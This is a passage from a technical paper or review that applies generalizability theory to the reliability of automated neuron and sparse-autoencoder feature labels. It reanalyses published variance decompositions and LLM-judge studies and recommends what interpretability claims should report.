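$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{0.05}{1} + \frac{0.25}{4} + \frac{0.10}{2} + \frac{0.20}{8} = 0.1875, \qquad G = \frac{0.40}{0.5875} \approx 0.68$$

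The dataset and rater main effects add $0.05/4 + 0.05/2 = 0.0375$ to the error, so $\Phi$ is 0.40/0.625, or 0.64. Other ways of spending the same eight ratings do worse:

| Thresholds | Datasets | Raters | Ratings per unit | $G$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
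| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With one threshold and a fixed number of ratings, $G$ is highest when the ratio of datasets to raters equals the ratio of the variances of their interactions with the unit, here 0.25 to 0.10. Four datasets and two raters come close to that ratio. With one dataset, adding raters soon stops helping, because even infinitely many would not reduce the 0.25 or the 0.05, and $G$ could not exceed 0.40/0.70, or 0.57.

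If a conventional rater study has eight raters score every unit on the same dataset at the same threshold, it cannot separate out the part of the variance between units that is specific to that dataset. The variance between units appears to be 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.70, and the ICC for the average of eight raters is 0.95. That ICC is correct for new raters on the old dataset, but for new raters on a new dataset at a new threshold, the same scores have a $G$ of 0.54.

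The best allocation depends on variance components that researchers have to estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies every factor likely to vary in use. In its applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. The main one was most often the choice of judge model, while temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and repeated runs mattered much less. Those results come from other measurement tasks, and datasets might matter more for labels. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated the components directly for feature scores.

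### Fixed and random facets

The coefficients so far treat every facet as random, meaning that the conditions in the study are a sample from a larger set. A facet is fixed if the conclusion covers only the conditions actually used. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) use both kinds of facet in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, where two people and seven language models scored 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. They treat raters and writing tasks as random because future exams will use others, and the type of task as fixed because every exam will include both a story and an email.

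Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the unit out of the error and into the universe score. In the invented example, fixing the threshold raises $G$ for four datasets and two raters from 0.68 to 0.45/0.5875, or 0.77. This increase comes from narrowing the claim, not from better measurement. Fixing both the threshold and the dataset raises $G$ for eight raters from 0.54 to 0.95. Fixing the dataset is legitimate for someone who will use the feature only on that kind of text, provided the label or the report includes that restriction.

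Thresholds don't fit the random model well. Nobody draws them by lot from a population, and they have an order. Suppose a unit's score changes by $b_n$ each time the share of inputs that count as "on" doubles. The unit-by-threshold component is then

$$\sigma^2_{nt} = \sigma^2_b \,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the base-2 logarithm of that share, $\mathrm{Var}(x_t)$ is its variance over the chosen thresholds, and $\sigma^2_b$ is the variance of $b_n$ across units. If one researcher compares the top 0.5%, 1% and 2% and another compares the top 0.5%, 2% and 8%, the second set has twice the spacing and four times the component. In the invented example, 0.05 would become 0.20, and $G$ for four datasets and two raters would fall from 0.68 to 0.54 without any change in the units.

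A threshold component therefore means little without the range of thresholds it covers. A researcher could sample thresholds from a range of interchangeable settings, such as 0.5% to 2%, and treat the threshold as fixed outside that range, so that averaging across thresholds doesn't hide cases like the unit that responds to both snow and dogs.

### When the result is a category

The model needs numbers, and a label is not a number. One solution is to score every pair of unit and concept. If $Y_{nctdr}$ is the score of concept $c$ for unit $n$, for instance an IoU, the model gains a set of terms for concepts, and two of them are particularly useful:

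- $\sigma^2_{nc}$ is large if different concepts suit different units. A label is informative only to the extent that this component is large.
- $\sigma^2_{cd}$ is large if a concept scores higher on one dataset for all units alike, as "dog" might on Pascal, which has a much larger share of dog pictures than ADE20k.

A decomposition by pairs would help answer the question that Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment left open, because a change specific to one neuron belongs to the three-way term $\sigma^2_{ncd}$, while a change due to the contents of the datasets belongs to $\sigma^2_{cd}$. The separation would be imperfect for IoU, because its ceiling depends on the size of the concept, and a change in that ceiling doesn't shift every unit's score by the same amount.

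High reliability for the scores of pairs still doesn't guarantee a stable label, which depends on the gap between the two best concepts. If the errors in two scores are independent and roughly normal, with relative error variance $\sigma^2_\delta$ each, the gap has to be at least

$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

before someone can be reasonably confident of the order. Neuron 383's scores for "bed" and "curtain" on ADE20k differ by only 0.005, so the standard error of each would have to be below about 0.002 to separate them.

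Free-text labels have no common list of concepts to score. A researcher could instead measure agreement directly, with one chance-corrected figure for pairs of labels that differ only in the rater, another for pairs that differ only in the dataset, and a third for pairs that differ in both. Comparing these figures shows which facet matters most. But unlike variances, they don't shrink by a simple rule when someone adds raters, so the researcher would need a simulation to predict how reliable a majority label would be.

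### Too few conditions

A coefficient can have a very wide interval even when it is based on many measurements. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three kinds of scaffold (software that breaks a task into steps or distributes it among several copies of a model). He used 60,112 scored answers to examine whether an overall safety score would rank the models the same way on other benchmarks and in other scaffolds. $G$ was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

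The interval is wide because Gringras estimated the variance between models from only five models, after excluding a sixth for missing data. More answers per model would barely have narrowed it. The estimate also depended on details of the analysis. It was 0.58 without one of the benchmarks, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero. Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single safety score to decide whether to release a model.

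The difficulty with labels is that studies rarely have more than a handful of datasets or raters, though they can easily include a thousand units. A main-effect variance estimated from four datasets has 3 degrees of freedom, and if the effects are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. In the invented example, this uncertainty alone means that $\Phi$ could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.65. With two raters there is 1 degree of freedom, and the upper end of the interval is about a thousand times the estimate. $G$ doesn't include these main effects, so it is usually more certain than $\Phi$.

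The interaction estimates seem much more precise, since a thousand units on four datasets give almost 3,000 degrees of freedom, but that precision only applies to datasets like those four. If all four are collections of English web pages, $\sigma^2_{nd}$ describes how units vary between such collections, and it may be far too small for someone interested in French text or computer code.

Adding facets makes estimation harder. Shavelson and Webb call the variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory, and point out that the estimate for the objects is usually among the least stable because it includes the errors of several other components. A researcher who includes every facet in a small study may learn very little about any of them.

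Estimates can even be negative, although no variance can be. With one facet, the usual estimate of the variance between units is

$$\hat\sigma^2_n = \frac{MS_n - MS_{res}}{m_r}$$

where $MS_n$ is $m_r$ times the variance of the units' average scores, and $MS_{res}$ is the variance that remains after removing the averages of units and raters. For Shrout and Fleiss's judges, this is (11.24 − 1.02)/4, or 2.56. If units hardly differ, $MS_n$ can be smaller than $MS_{res}$ by chance. Some of van der Ben and colleagues' ICCs for feature scores are negative.

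Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative variance estimate with zero and using the zero in later calculations. Shavelson and Webb note that this biases the remaining estimates and amounts to admitting that the original model was wrong. They prefer Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values. A clearly negative estimate deserves more attention than a slightly negative one, since it may mean that the model doesn't fit the way the data were collected.

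### What is being compared

The same scores can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 judgments in which language models scored other models' answers from 0 to 5. Most earlier studies that applied generalizability theory to language models measured how reliably a rater scores an individual item. Anand instead made the system being tested the object of measurement. Each of the 42 systems was a language model with a particular prompt configuration, and each of the 14 models had three configurations.

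With one judge, the error in a system's average score includes the system-by-judge interaction $\sigma^2_{sj}$, which no number of questions can reduce. As the number of questions grows, $G$ therefore approaches a ceiling:

$$G \to \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj}}$$

Anand estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

| Object of measurement | Judges the conclusion covers | Ceiling with one judge |
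|---|---|---|
| System (model with a prompt configuration) | All nine | 0.60 |
| System | Six current models | 0.80 |
| Model | All nine | 0.40 |

Anand included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one among the nine judges to study how much the choice of judge matters. Leaving them out raises the ceiling because the remaining judges disagree less. Treating the model as the object of measurement lowers the ceiling because more than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from the prompt configurations. A reader would need to know what is being compared and which judges are included before treating any of these figures as the reliability of MT-Bench.

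The ceiling also applies to comparisons of autoencoders, where the autoencoder is the object of measurement and its features correspond to Anand's questions. If a researcher scores a million features from each design on one corpus with one scorer, the features' errors average out, but any bias of that corpus or scorer toward one design remains. Resampling features or texts from that corpus doesn't capture this uncertainty. Anand found that resampling only the questions made error margins too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it ignored the judges.

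$G$ also depends on how much the measured objects differ from one another. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) counted the brands that language models named when asked for recommendations. With five runs per question, $G$ was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 across five versions of one question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The five versions would have had similar counts even with perfect measurement. Keeping only features with good scores also lowers $G$, because the remaining features differ less. If this filtering cut the unit component in the invented example from 0.40 to 0.10 and left the errors unchanged, $G$ for four datasets and two raters would fall from 0.68 to 0.35.

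Changing the question raters answer can help more than adding raters. When Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99 (interval 0.93 to 1, from only 11 systems), and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each comparison had to run in both orders. Researchers could similarly ask a scorer which of two candidate labels fits a feature better, though the improvement may not carry over.

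### Errors that all raters share

Averaging over raters removes only errors on which they differ. A bias that every explainer shares is part of the universe score, so $G$ can be close to 1 even when all the labels are wrong in the same way.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found an example of this in education. They had 16 language models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and rate the teaching on seven dimensions. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to those of trained observers, and were often negatively related to how much the students learned. Combining the models made this worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous ratings. When they decomposed the errors, the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance, so changing the model or prompt could not remove most of the error.

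Anand's data contain a milder example, from a set of article summaries that experts had also rated. Going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised repeatability ($G$) from 0.71 to 0.96, but accuracy, measured by rank correlation with the experts, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Counting models can exaggerate the number of independent raters, even for errors that differ between raters. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. The same model from two providers gave almost identical results. Three explainers from one company are therefore a narrower sample than three from different companies. Technical faults can have a similar effect. In Anand's study, a server initially returned stored answers for 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the judges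 look perfectly consistent.

### Which networks a finding should cover

The model has no term for the network because units are nested within networks, and nobody can measure the same unit in two of them. Neuron 257 in one ResNet18 has no particular relation to neuron 257 in another, even if both networks were trained on the same data.

Broader claims can still hold across networks, such as the claim that image classifiers of a certain kind contain a dog detector. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers who make such claims seldom say which population of models they mean or why the models they studied represent it. He also asks what it would mean for two networks to have the same component. The components could do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other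 components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. A claim might hold in one of these respects but not in another.

Trott tested this on attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. He looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token in language models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. Such heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps. Their position varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. "Models of this family develop such a head early in training" is therefore a better-supported generalization than "the head is in layer 3". Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on them, and heads this simple are probably among the easiest cases.

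One objection is that interpretability studies single cases. A historian can explain one war without a theory of all wars, and a researcher might want to understand one network because millions of people use it. Trott accepts that generalizing across models would then be irrelevant. He replies that many researchers hope for general findings, and that the work would be far more manageable if components recurred across networks, because researchers would not have to start again with every new model. Automated labeling weakens that argument, since relabeling a new model's features now takes fairly little work. Trott answers that people would still need a theory to explain how the resulting catalogs of components resemble one another and why.

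The objection justifies treating the network as a fixed facet in some studies, but it doesn't justify fixing the other facets. Suppose a company monitors one deployed model with one feature labeled "legal text". The company can ignore other models, but its users will keep sending new kinds of text. If the label was right only for the corpus and the explainer that produced it, the monitor will fail even on that model.

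## A measured variance decomposition of automated scores

Planning a study with generalizability theory requires variance components estimated from real data. For automated feature scores, the fullest estimates come from a study by van der Ben and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They concluded that scores depend more on choices such as the corpus and the example texts than on the design of the autoencoder. The scores are clearly unstable, but the evidence for the comparison with autoencoder design is weaker than it looks. Much of the instability also seems to come from the texts used for scoring rather than from the labels.

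### Five experiments

The study covers features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual one. In the basic procedure, the researchers ran 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, through the model. Gemini Flash read the ten texts that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a label. It then scored the label on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Each experiment changed one part of this procedure:

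| Experiment | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Corpora | The Pile, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draws | Five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly |
| Explainers | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Paraphrases | The original label and three rewordings by Gemini Flash |
| Architectures | Standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders |

BatchTopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and Matryoshka autoencoders learn features in nested groups. The features of one autoencoder have no counterparts in another, so the researchers could only compare average scores between architectures. In the other experiments they scored the same features, usually around 200 of them, under every condition and calculated an ICC. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

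| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpora | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainers | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrases | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on its simulation or detection score. This might partly be because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the rewordings, so van der Ben and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini as the paraphraser on Pythia. The ICCs for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) stayed high, but the ICC for purity fell to 0.46. Changing the explainer reduced reliability more than rewording did, and changing the texts preserved almost none of the original differences between features.

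Fuzzing did badly even across paraphrases, but its average was only 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This low average may be a problem with the implementation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recalculated fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features and found an average accuracy of 0.84. Those scores have a different weakness, since a rule that ignored the label and only checked whether the middle token was marked reached about 0.98.

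### Steady averages, changing rankings

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten highest-scoring features under each pair of conditions. They report the overlap relative to chance, which for Pythia works out to roughly these numbers of shared features out of ten:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Corpora | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 |
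| Explainers | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Paraphrases | 7 | 9 | 0.4 |

A researcher who picked the ten best features by simulation score would therefore get an almost entirely different list with another draw or corpus. Average scores often change too little to show this. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws and between 0.66 and 0.69 across corpora.

Detection scores have an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but the two explainers' top-ten lists share only one feature. Ties are a likely reason. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers on twenty texts, so it moves in steps of 0.05, and about 250 features are spread over only a few values. The choice of which tied features make the top ten is then arbitrary.

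### What the variance shares contain

To compare all the conditions, van der Ben and colleagues fitted a variance components model. Their appendix gives these shares:

| Score and model | Corpora | Draws | Explainers | Paraphrases | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection, Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
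| Purity, Pythia | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Detection, Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Purity, Apertus | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The main text gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia. In every row, architecture accounts for less of the variance than the other four sources combined, which is the study's main finding.

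The variance shares add up to about 100% but leave out differences between features, so they can't be used to calculate a generalizability coefficient. The model also treats a score as an overall average plus separate effects for the feature, corpus, draw, explainer and architecture, with no interaction between feature and condition. Under such a model, a new draw shifts every feature's score by the same amount and can't change the ranking. But the top-ten lists changed almost completely, so the missing interaction and noise must together be large.

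The published shares seem to include the interaction. For simulation on Pythia, the published ICCs, averages and standard deviations imply that a single feature's score has a variance of about 0.107 across corpora, 0.120 across draws, 0.014 across explainers and 0.014 across paraphrases. The variance between the averages of the three architectures is 0.006. These variances are 41%, 46%, 5%, 5% and 2% of their total, close to the published 38%, 50%, 5%, 4% and 2%.

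If so, the study's main comparison is lopsided. The shares for corpora, draws, explainers and paraphrases include shifts that affect all features, changes specific to one feature, and noise. The share for architectures can include only a difference between averages. Someone choosing between two autoencoders cares about averages, so a fairer comparison is how far each choice moved them. For Pythia, the gaps between the highest and lowest average were:

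| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Corpora | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Architectures | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrases | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Explainers | 0.01 | 0.01 |

By this measure, architecture matters about as much as the corpus and more than the explainer or the wording. The researchers call all the differences between architectures on Apertus small, but average detection was 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. They are still right to warn that if two papers used different corpora or draws, a difference between their scores is weak evidence about their autoencoders.

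The variance shares for corpora and draws also overlap, because a new corpus, like a new draw, gives the explainer new examples and the scorer new texts. On Pythia, detection has an ICC of 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across draws, so there is little sign that a new corpus affects scores more than any other change of texts. This comparison is rough, because scores varied more between features in the corpus experiment. The result is consistent with the researchers' observation that rankings changed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They took this as a sign of sampling noise rather than features specialized for one domain.

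Each experiment changed one condition and left the others at their usual settings, so the data can't show whether, for instance, the explainer matters more on computer code than on ordinary text. The study also included only two explainers and three architectures. For simulation on Pythia, the explainers' share of the variance has a 95% interval of 4% to 7%, which is much too narrow to cover explainers outside the study. Van der Ben and colleagues call the estimates approximate because the design is only partly crossed.

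### Why some ICCs are negative

A slightly negative ICC normally means only that the true value is close to zero, but the study describes the negative ICC for simulation across draws as a sign that rankings are less consistent than chance. For simulation on Pythia, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.04, which includes zero. On Apertus, the whole interval is below zero, which suggests that something other than sampling error lowered the estimate.

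For draws, the researchers used the one-way ICC, which treats every difference between a feature's five scores as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, warn that this form is misleading if some conditions raise or lower all the scores together. Let $MS_n$ be five times the variance of the features' average scores, and $MS_w$ the average variance of the five scores within a feature. If the shifts between draws have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}$, then the one-way estimate of the variance between features is

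$$\frac{MS_n - MS_w}{5} \approx \sigma^2_n - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{5}$$

It becomes negative when the shifts are large enough, even if the features really differ. In this study, the shifts in simulation were very large:

| Draw | Average, Pythia | Average, Apertus | Feature 2208 of Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
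| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

The program probably reused the same random numbers for every feature, so a given draw always took the same places in the list of 100 texts. The average scores for different draws, taken over the 239 Pythia features, differ by up to 0.65, and the pattern is nearly the same for two unrelated models. If the program had drawn texts independently for each feature, chance variation would have averaged out, leaving typical differences of only about 0.02.

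The published averages and standard deviations are enough to separate the shifts from the rest, assuming that every feature was scored in every draw. For Pythia, the result is:

| Score | Differences between features | Shifts between draws | Interaction and noise | Published ICC | ICC without the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 7% | 44% | 49% | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Detection | 18% | 1% | 81% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
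| Fuzzing | 35% | 1% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Purity | 7% | 40% | 53% | −0.01 | 0.12 |

On Apertus, removing the shifts raises the ICC to 0.04 for simulation and 0.01 for purity. The rankings are therefore close to random on both models, but not worse than random. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the one-way, absolute-agreement and consistency ICCs together. If the consistency ICC is higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, there are shifts, and researchers should report these two and drop the one-way ICC.

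### Scores from twenty texts

Some of the remaining noise comes from using so few texts. The detection score here is an AUC based on ten activating texts and ten others. With yes-or-no answers, it equals $(h+c)/2$, where $h$ is the share of activating texts that the scorer recognizes and $c$ is the share of other texts that it correctly rejects. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

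$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{10} + \frac{c(1-c)}{10}}$$

With $h = c = 0.65$, the standard error is 0.107. If the scorer gave graded answers instead, the standard error would be about 0.10 for an AUC of 0.8 and 0.13 for an AUC of 0.65, using a common approximation. Two equally good labels could easily differ by 0.15 by chance.

Yet within a single draw, the detection scores of different features had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. That spread includes real differences between features, so the actual error must be smaller than calculated. This may be because the scorer rarely marked texts as activating. If it marked a quarter of the activating texts and none of the others, the average score would be 0.625, about what the study found, and the standard error would be 0.068.

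Scores also seem to have a ceiling. In the examples that van der Ben and colleagues print for seven features, 16 of the 31 detection scores are exactly 0.65, and none is higher. A ceiling would reduce the noise but also hide real differences between features.

The ICC for detection is low because the real differences between features are small, even compared with the modest noise in their scores. A feature's score typically changed by about 0.05, or one answer in twenty, from one draw to the next, while the real differences between features had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. If all the noise came from the choice of texts, raising the ICC from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 13 times as many texts, or 270 per feature.

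Simulation may be even more sensitive to the number of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as a correlation over tokens, but under the prompt they print, the scorer gives one number per text. The standard error of a correlation $r$ over $m$ texts is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{m-1}$. For a correlation of 0.2, that is 0.32 with ten texts and 0.22 with twenty. After removing the shifts between draws, a feature's simulation score on Pythia varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, so sampling could account for nearly all of this variation.

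Scoring sets this small are common. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, scores each label on 14 texts: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two chosen with probability proportional to activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also uses 14 texts, in a different mixture. If a scorer is right on 80% of such texts, the standard error of one label's score is again 0.107.

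Small sets of texts cause much less error when researchers average scores over many features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how *SAEBench* averages accuracy over 1,000 features, which reduces an error of 0.107 to about 0.003. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran the benchmark with five random seeds and concluded that one run is enough for almost any plausible comparison of these averages. A different corpus or scorer could still change the result. Fourteen texts per feature can therefore be enough to compare autoencoders even when they are far too few to choose between features.

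### Same label, different scores

In the draw experiment, each draw supplied both the examples for a new label and the texts for scoring it, so a change in score could come from either. Feature 2208 of Pythia helps separate the two because its five labels were nearly identical. The first, second and fourth draws all gave the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the wording was the same, the difference must come from the scoring.

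Most of the instability in this feature's simulation score is shared with other Pythia features. In every draw but the second of the five, the score was within 0.09 of the average for all Pythia features. The feature's detection score was 0.65 in all five draws, but this apparent stability may only reflect a ceiling on the score.

Labels can also differ across corpora while the scores stay similar. For one Apertus feature, the labels from the four corpora each described something different: headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82, so a researcher who looked only at the scores would have considered the feature stable.

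These are selected examples, but averages over all the features show the same pattern as Feature 2208. On Pythia, labels from different draws were more alike (average embedding similarity 0.89) than labels from different explainers (0.85). Yet scores varied much less across explainers than across draws, with an ICC for simulation of 0.57 across explainers and −0.02 across draws. The opposite would be expected if changes in the labels caused most of the instability. The main difference between the two comparisons is that the two explainers worked from the same texts.

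The labels' contribution can be roughly estimated if different draws change labels no more than different explainers do. For both simulation and detection, the variance across explainers is about a quarter of the variance across draws that remains after removing the shifts. The other three quarters would then involve the scoring texts. This estimate could be far off, because embedding similarity is a poor measure of meaning and the two experiments produced very different scores. The average simulation score was around 0.75 for the explainers and 0.19 for the draws.

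Chen tests this more directly by keeping the labels fixed. A commercial model named Jev scored the labels of 49 GPT-2 features on two sets of texts, short snippets from Neuronpedia and longer passages cut at random positions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 between halves of the same set. Jev gave a number for every token, so each score used hundreds of predictions. The results suggest that rankings can stay largely the same when the texts change if the scoring is precise enough. When Jev scored identical inputs twice, its token-level predictions correlated at 0.995 or more, so its own randomness was negligible here.

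### Crossing labels with scoring texts

To separate unstable labels from unstable scores, a researcher could write five labels for each feature from five sets of examples, collect five other sets of texts for scoring, and score every label on every set. That gives a grid of 25 scores per feature. Van der Ben and colleagues have only the diagonal, where each label meets the texts from its own draw. For label $l$ and scoring set $s$ of feature $n$, the model is

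$$X_{nls} = \mu + \nu_n + \nu_{l:n} + \nu_{s:n} + \nu_{ls:n,e}$$

The colons mean that every feature has its own labels and its own scoring texts. The diagonal reveals only the sum $\sigma^2_l + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{ls,e}$, while the full grid gives each variance separately:

- If $\sigma^2_l$ is large, some labels are better than others on all the texts, and the explainer may need more examples.
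- If $\sigma^2_s$ is large, all of a feature's labels do well on some sets and badly on others, and the scoring sets should be larger.
- If $\sigma^2_{ls,e}$ is large, either different labels suit different texts or the scorer is inconsistent. Scoring some combinations twice would show which.

The right reliability figure again depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how well a feature can be labeled at all should count differences between labels as error. Someone who has already chosen a label and only wants to know how good it is should not. With $m_s$ scoring sets, the reliability of that label's score is

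$$\frac{\sigma^2_n + \sigma^2_l}{\sigma^2_n + \sigma^2_l + (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{ls,e})/m_s}$$

The program should draw texts separately for each feature, so that one unlucky draw doesn't shift every score. It should also keep the examples used for labeling out of the scoring sets. Van der Ben and colleagues call their scoring texts held out, but their basic procedure seems to use the ten strongest texts for both labeling and scoring. Chen found a similar overlap in delphi, an open-source labeling program, where the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts. The overlap is easy to avoid, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* does so by using separate texts for the two steps.

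Scoring the full grid would be feasible. The draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 calls to a language model, one for each label and one for each of its four scores. Scoring all 25 combinations of label and scoring set for the same 239 features would take about 25,000 calls, slightly more than the whole study used for Pythia. A grid of three labels and three scoring sets would take about 9,300.

The grid could also include corpora. In the corpus experiment, each label was scored only on texts from the corpus that produced it. For one Pythia feature, the Pile produced a label about bacterial infections (simulation score 0.87), and GitHub code produced one about computer viruses (0.79). Scoring each label on the other corpus would show whether either label describes the feature in general or the feature needs a broader one.

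Existing studies have filled in parts of such a grid. Kim and colleagues scored three labels for every feature in three ways, but did not repeat the scoring on several sets of texts. Chen scored 105 labels for the 49 GPT-2 features, mostly two per feature, on both the snippets and the longer passages. The same label scored best on both sets for 36 of the 49 features. But the best label also differed between two halves of the same set for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between the two sets. With around ten texts per feature, Chen could not tell whether changing the type of text changes which label is best.

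## What a claim about labels should report

A paper may claim that a unit detects buses, that ten particular features are the most interpretable in a network, or that one kind of autoencoder produces more interpretable features than another. These claims can be wrong for different reasons, so they need different evidence. Papers in a neighboring field often omit such evidence. Anand examined 227 papers that used language-model judges to compare AI systems. About 91% named the judge, but only 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% reported whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation.

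### Matching the evidence to the claim

The claim "this unit detects buses" depends on the content of one label. Whoever makes it should report, for a range of activation thresholds, what share of the activating pictures show a bus and what share of the buses activate the unit. They should also give these figures for a second dataset and list the rival labels found by bootstrapping. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a label should not be tested on the data that suggested it. With invented numbers, part of the report might read: "In the top 1% of activations, 84% of pictures show a bus in dataset A and 71% in dataset B. In the top 10%, the shares are 52% and 30%. The label was 'bus' in 81 of 100 resamples and 'van' in 15." A reader could then use the label for strong activations and distrust it for weaker ones.

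The claim "these are the ten most interpretable features" depends on how features rank against each other. The researcher should repeat the ranking with other texts, datasets and raters, and report how many of the ten stay in the top ten. The best scores in a large pool are partly luck, so the researcher should also rescore the ten features on fresh texts, which takes very little work. If scores have a reliability of 0.5, the pool averages 0.70 and the chosen features average 0.90, the chosen features will probably average about 0.80 when rescored.

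A claim that method A gives more interpretable features than method B compares average scores, and scoring many features can create false confidence in it. In an invented example, a researcher scores 1,000 features from each method on four corpora. Method A's average is higher by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.04 on three corpora and lower by 0.01 on the fourth, for an average lead of about 0.018. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin of error from sampling features is below 0.01, so the lead looks secure. But the four gaps vary so much that the 95% interval for the average gap across corpora in general runs from −0.018 to 0.053. The researcher should therefore report the gap under each condition as well as the overall average.

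The gap can also depend on which score is used. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues found that the standard autoencoder scored higher than the Matryoshka one on simulation (0.76 against 0.60) but slightly lower on detection (0.66 against 0.68).

Training is another source of variation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that features that recur across training runs get a perfect detection score about 4.5 times as often as features that don't. If one run finds more of the recurring features by chance, its average score may be higher for reasons unrelated to the method. A researcher can measure this variation by training with each method several times. A difference between two methods means little unless it is larger than the usual difference between runs of the same method.

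### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a test to run before interpreting scores, which they call the Stability Check. The researcher picks one condition, such as the draw of example texts, and repeats the evaluation several times with only that condition changed. Scores pass if they meet two requirements:

- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5.
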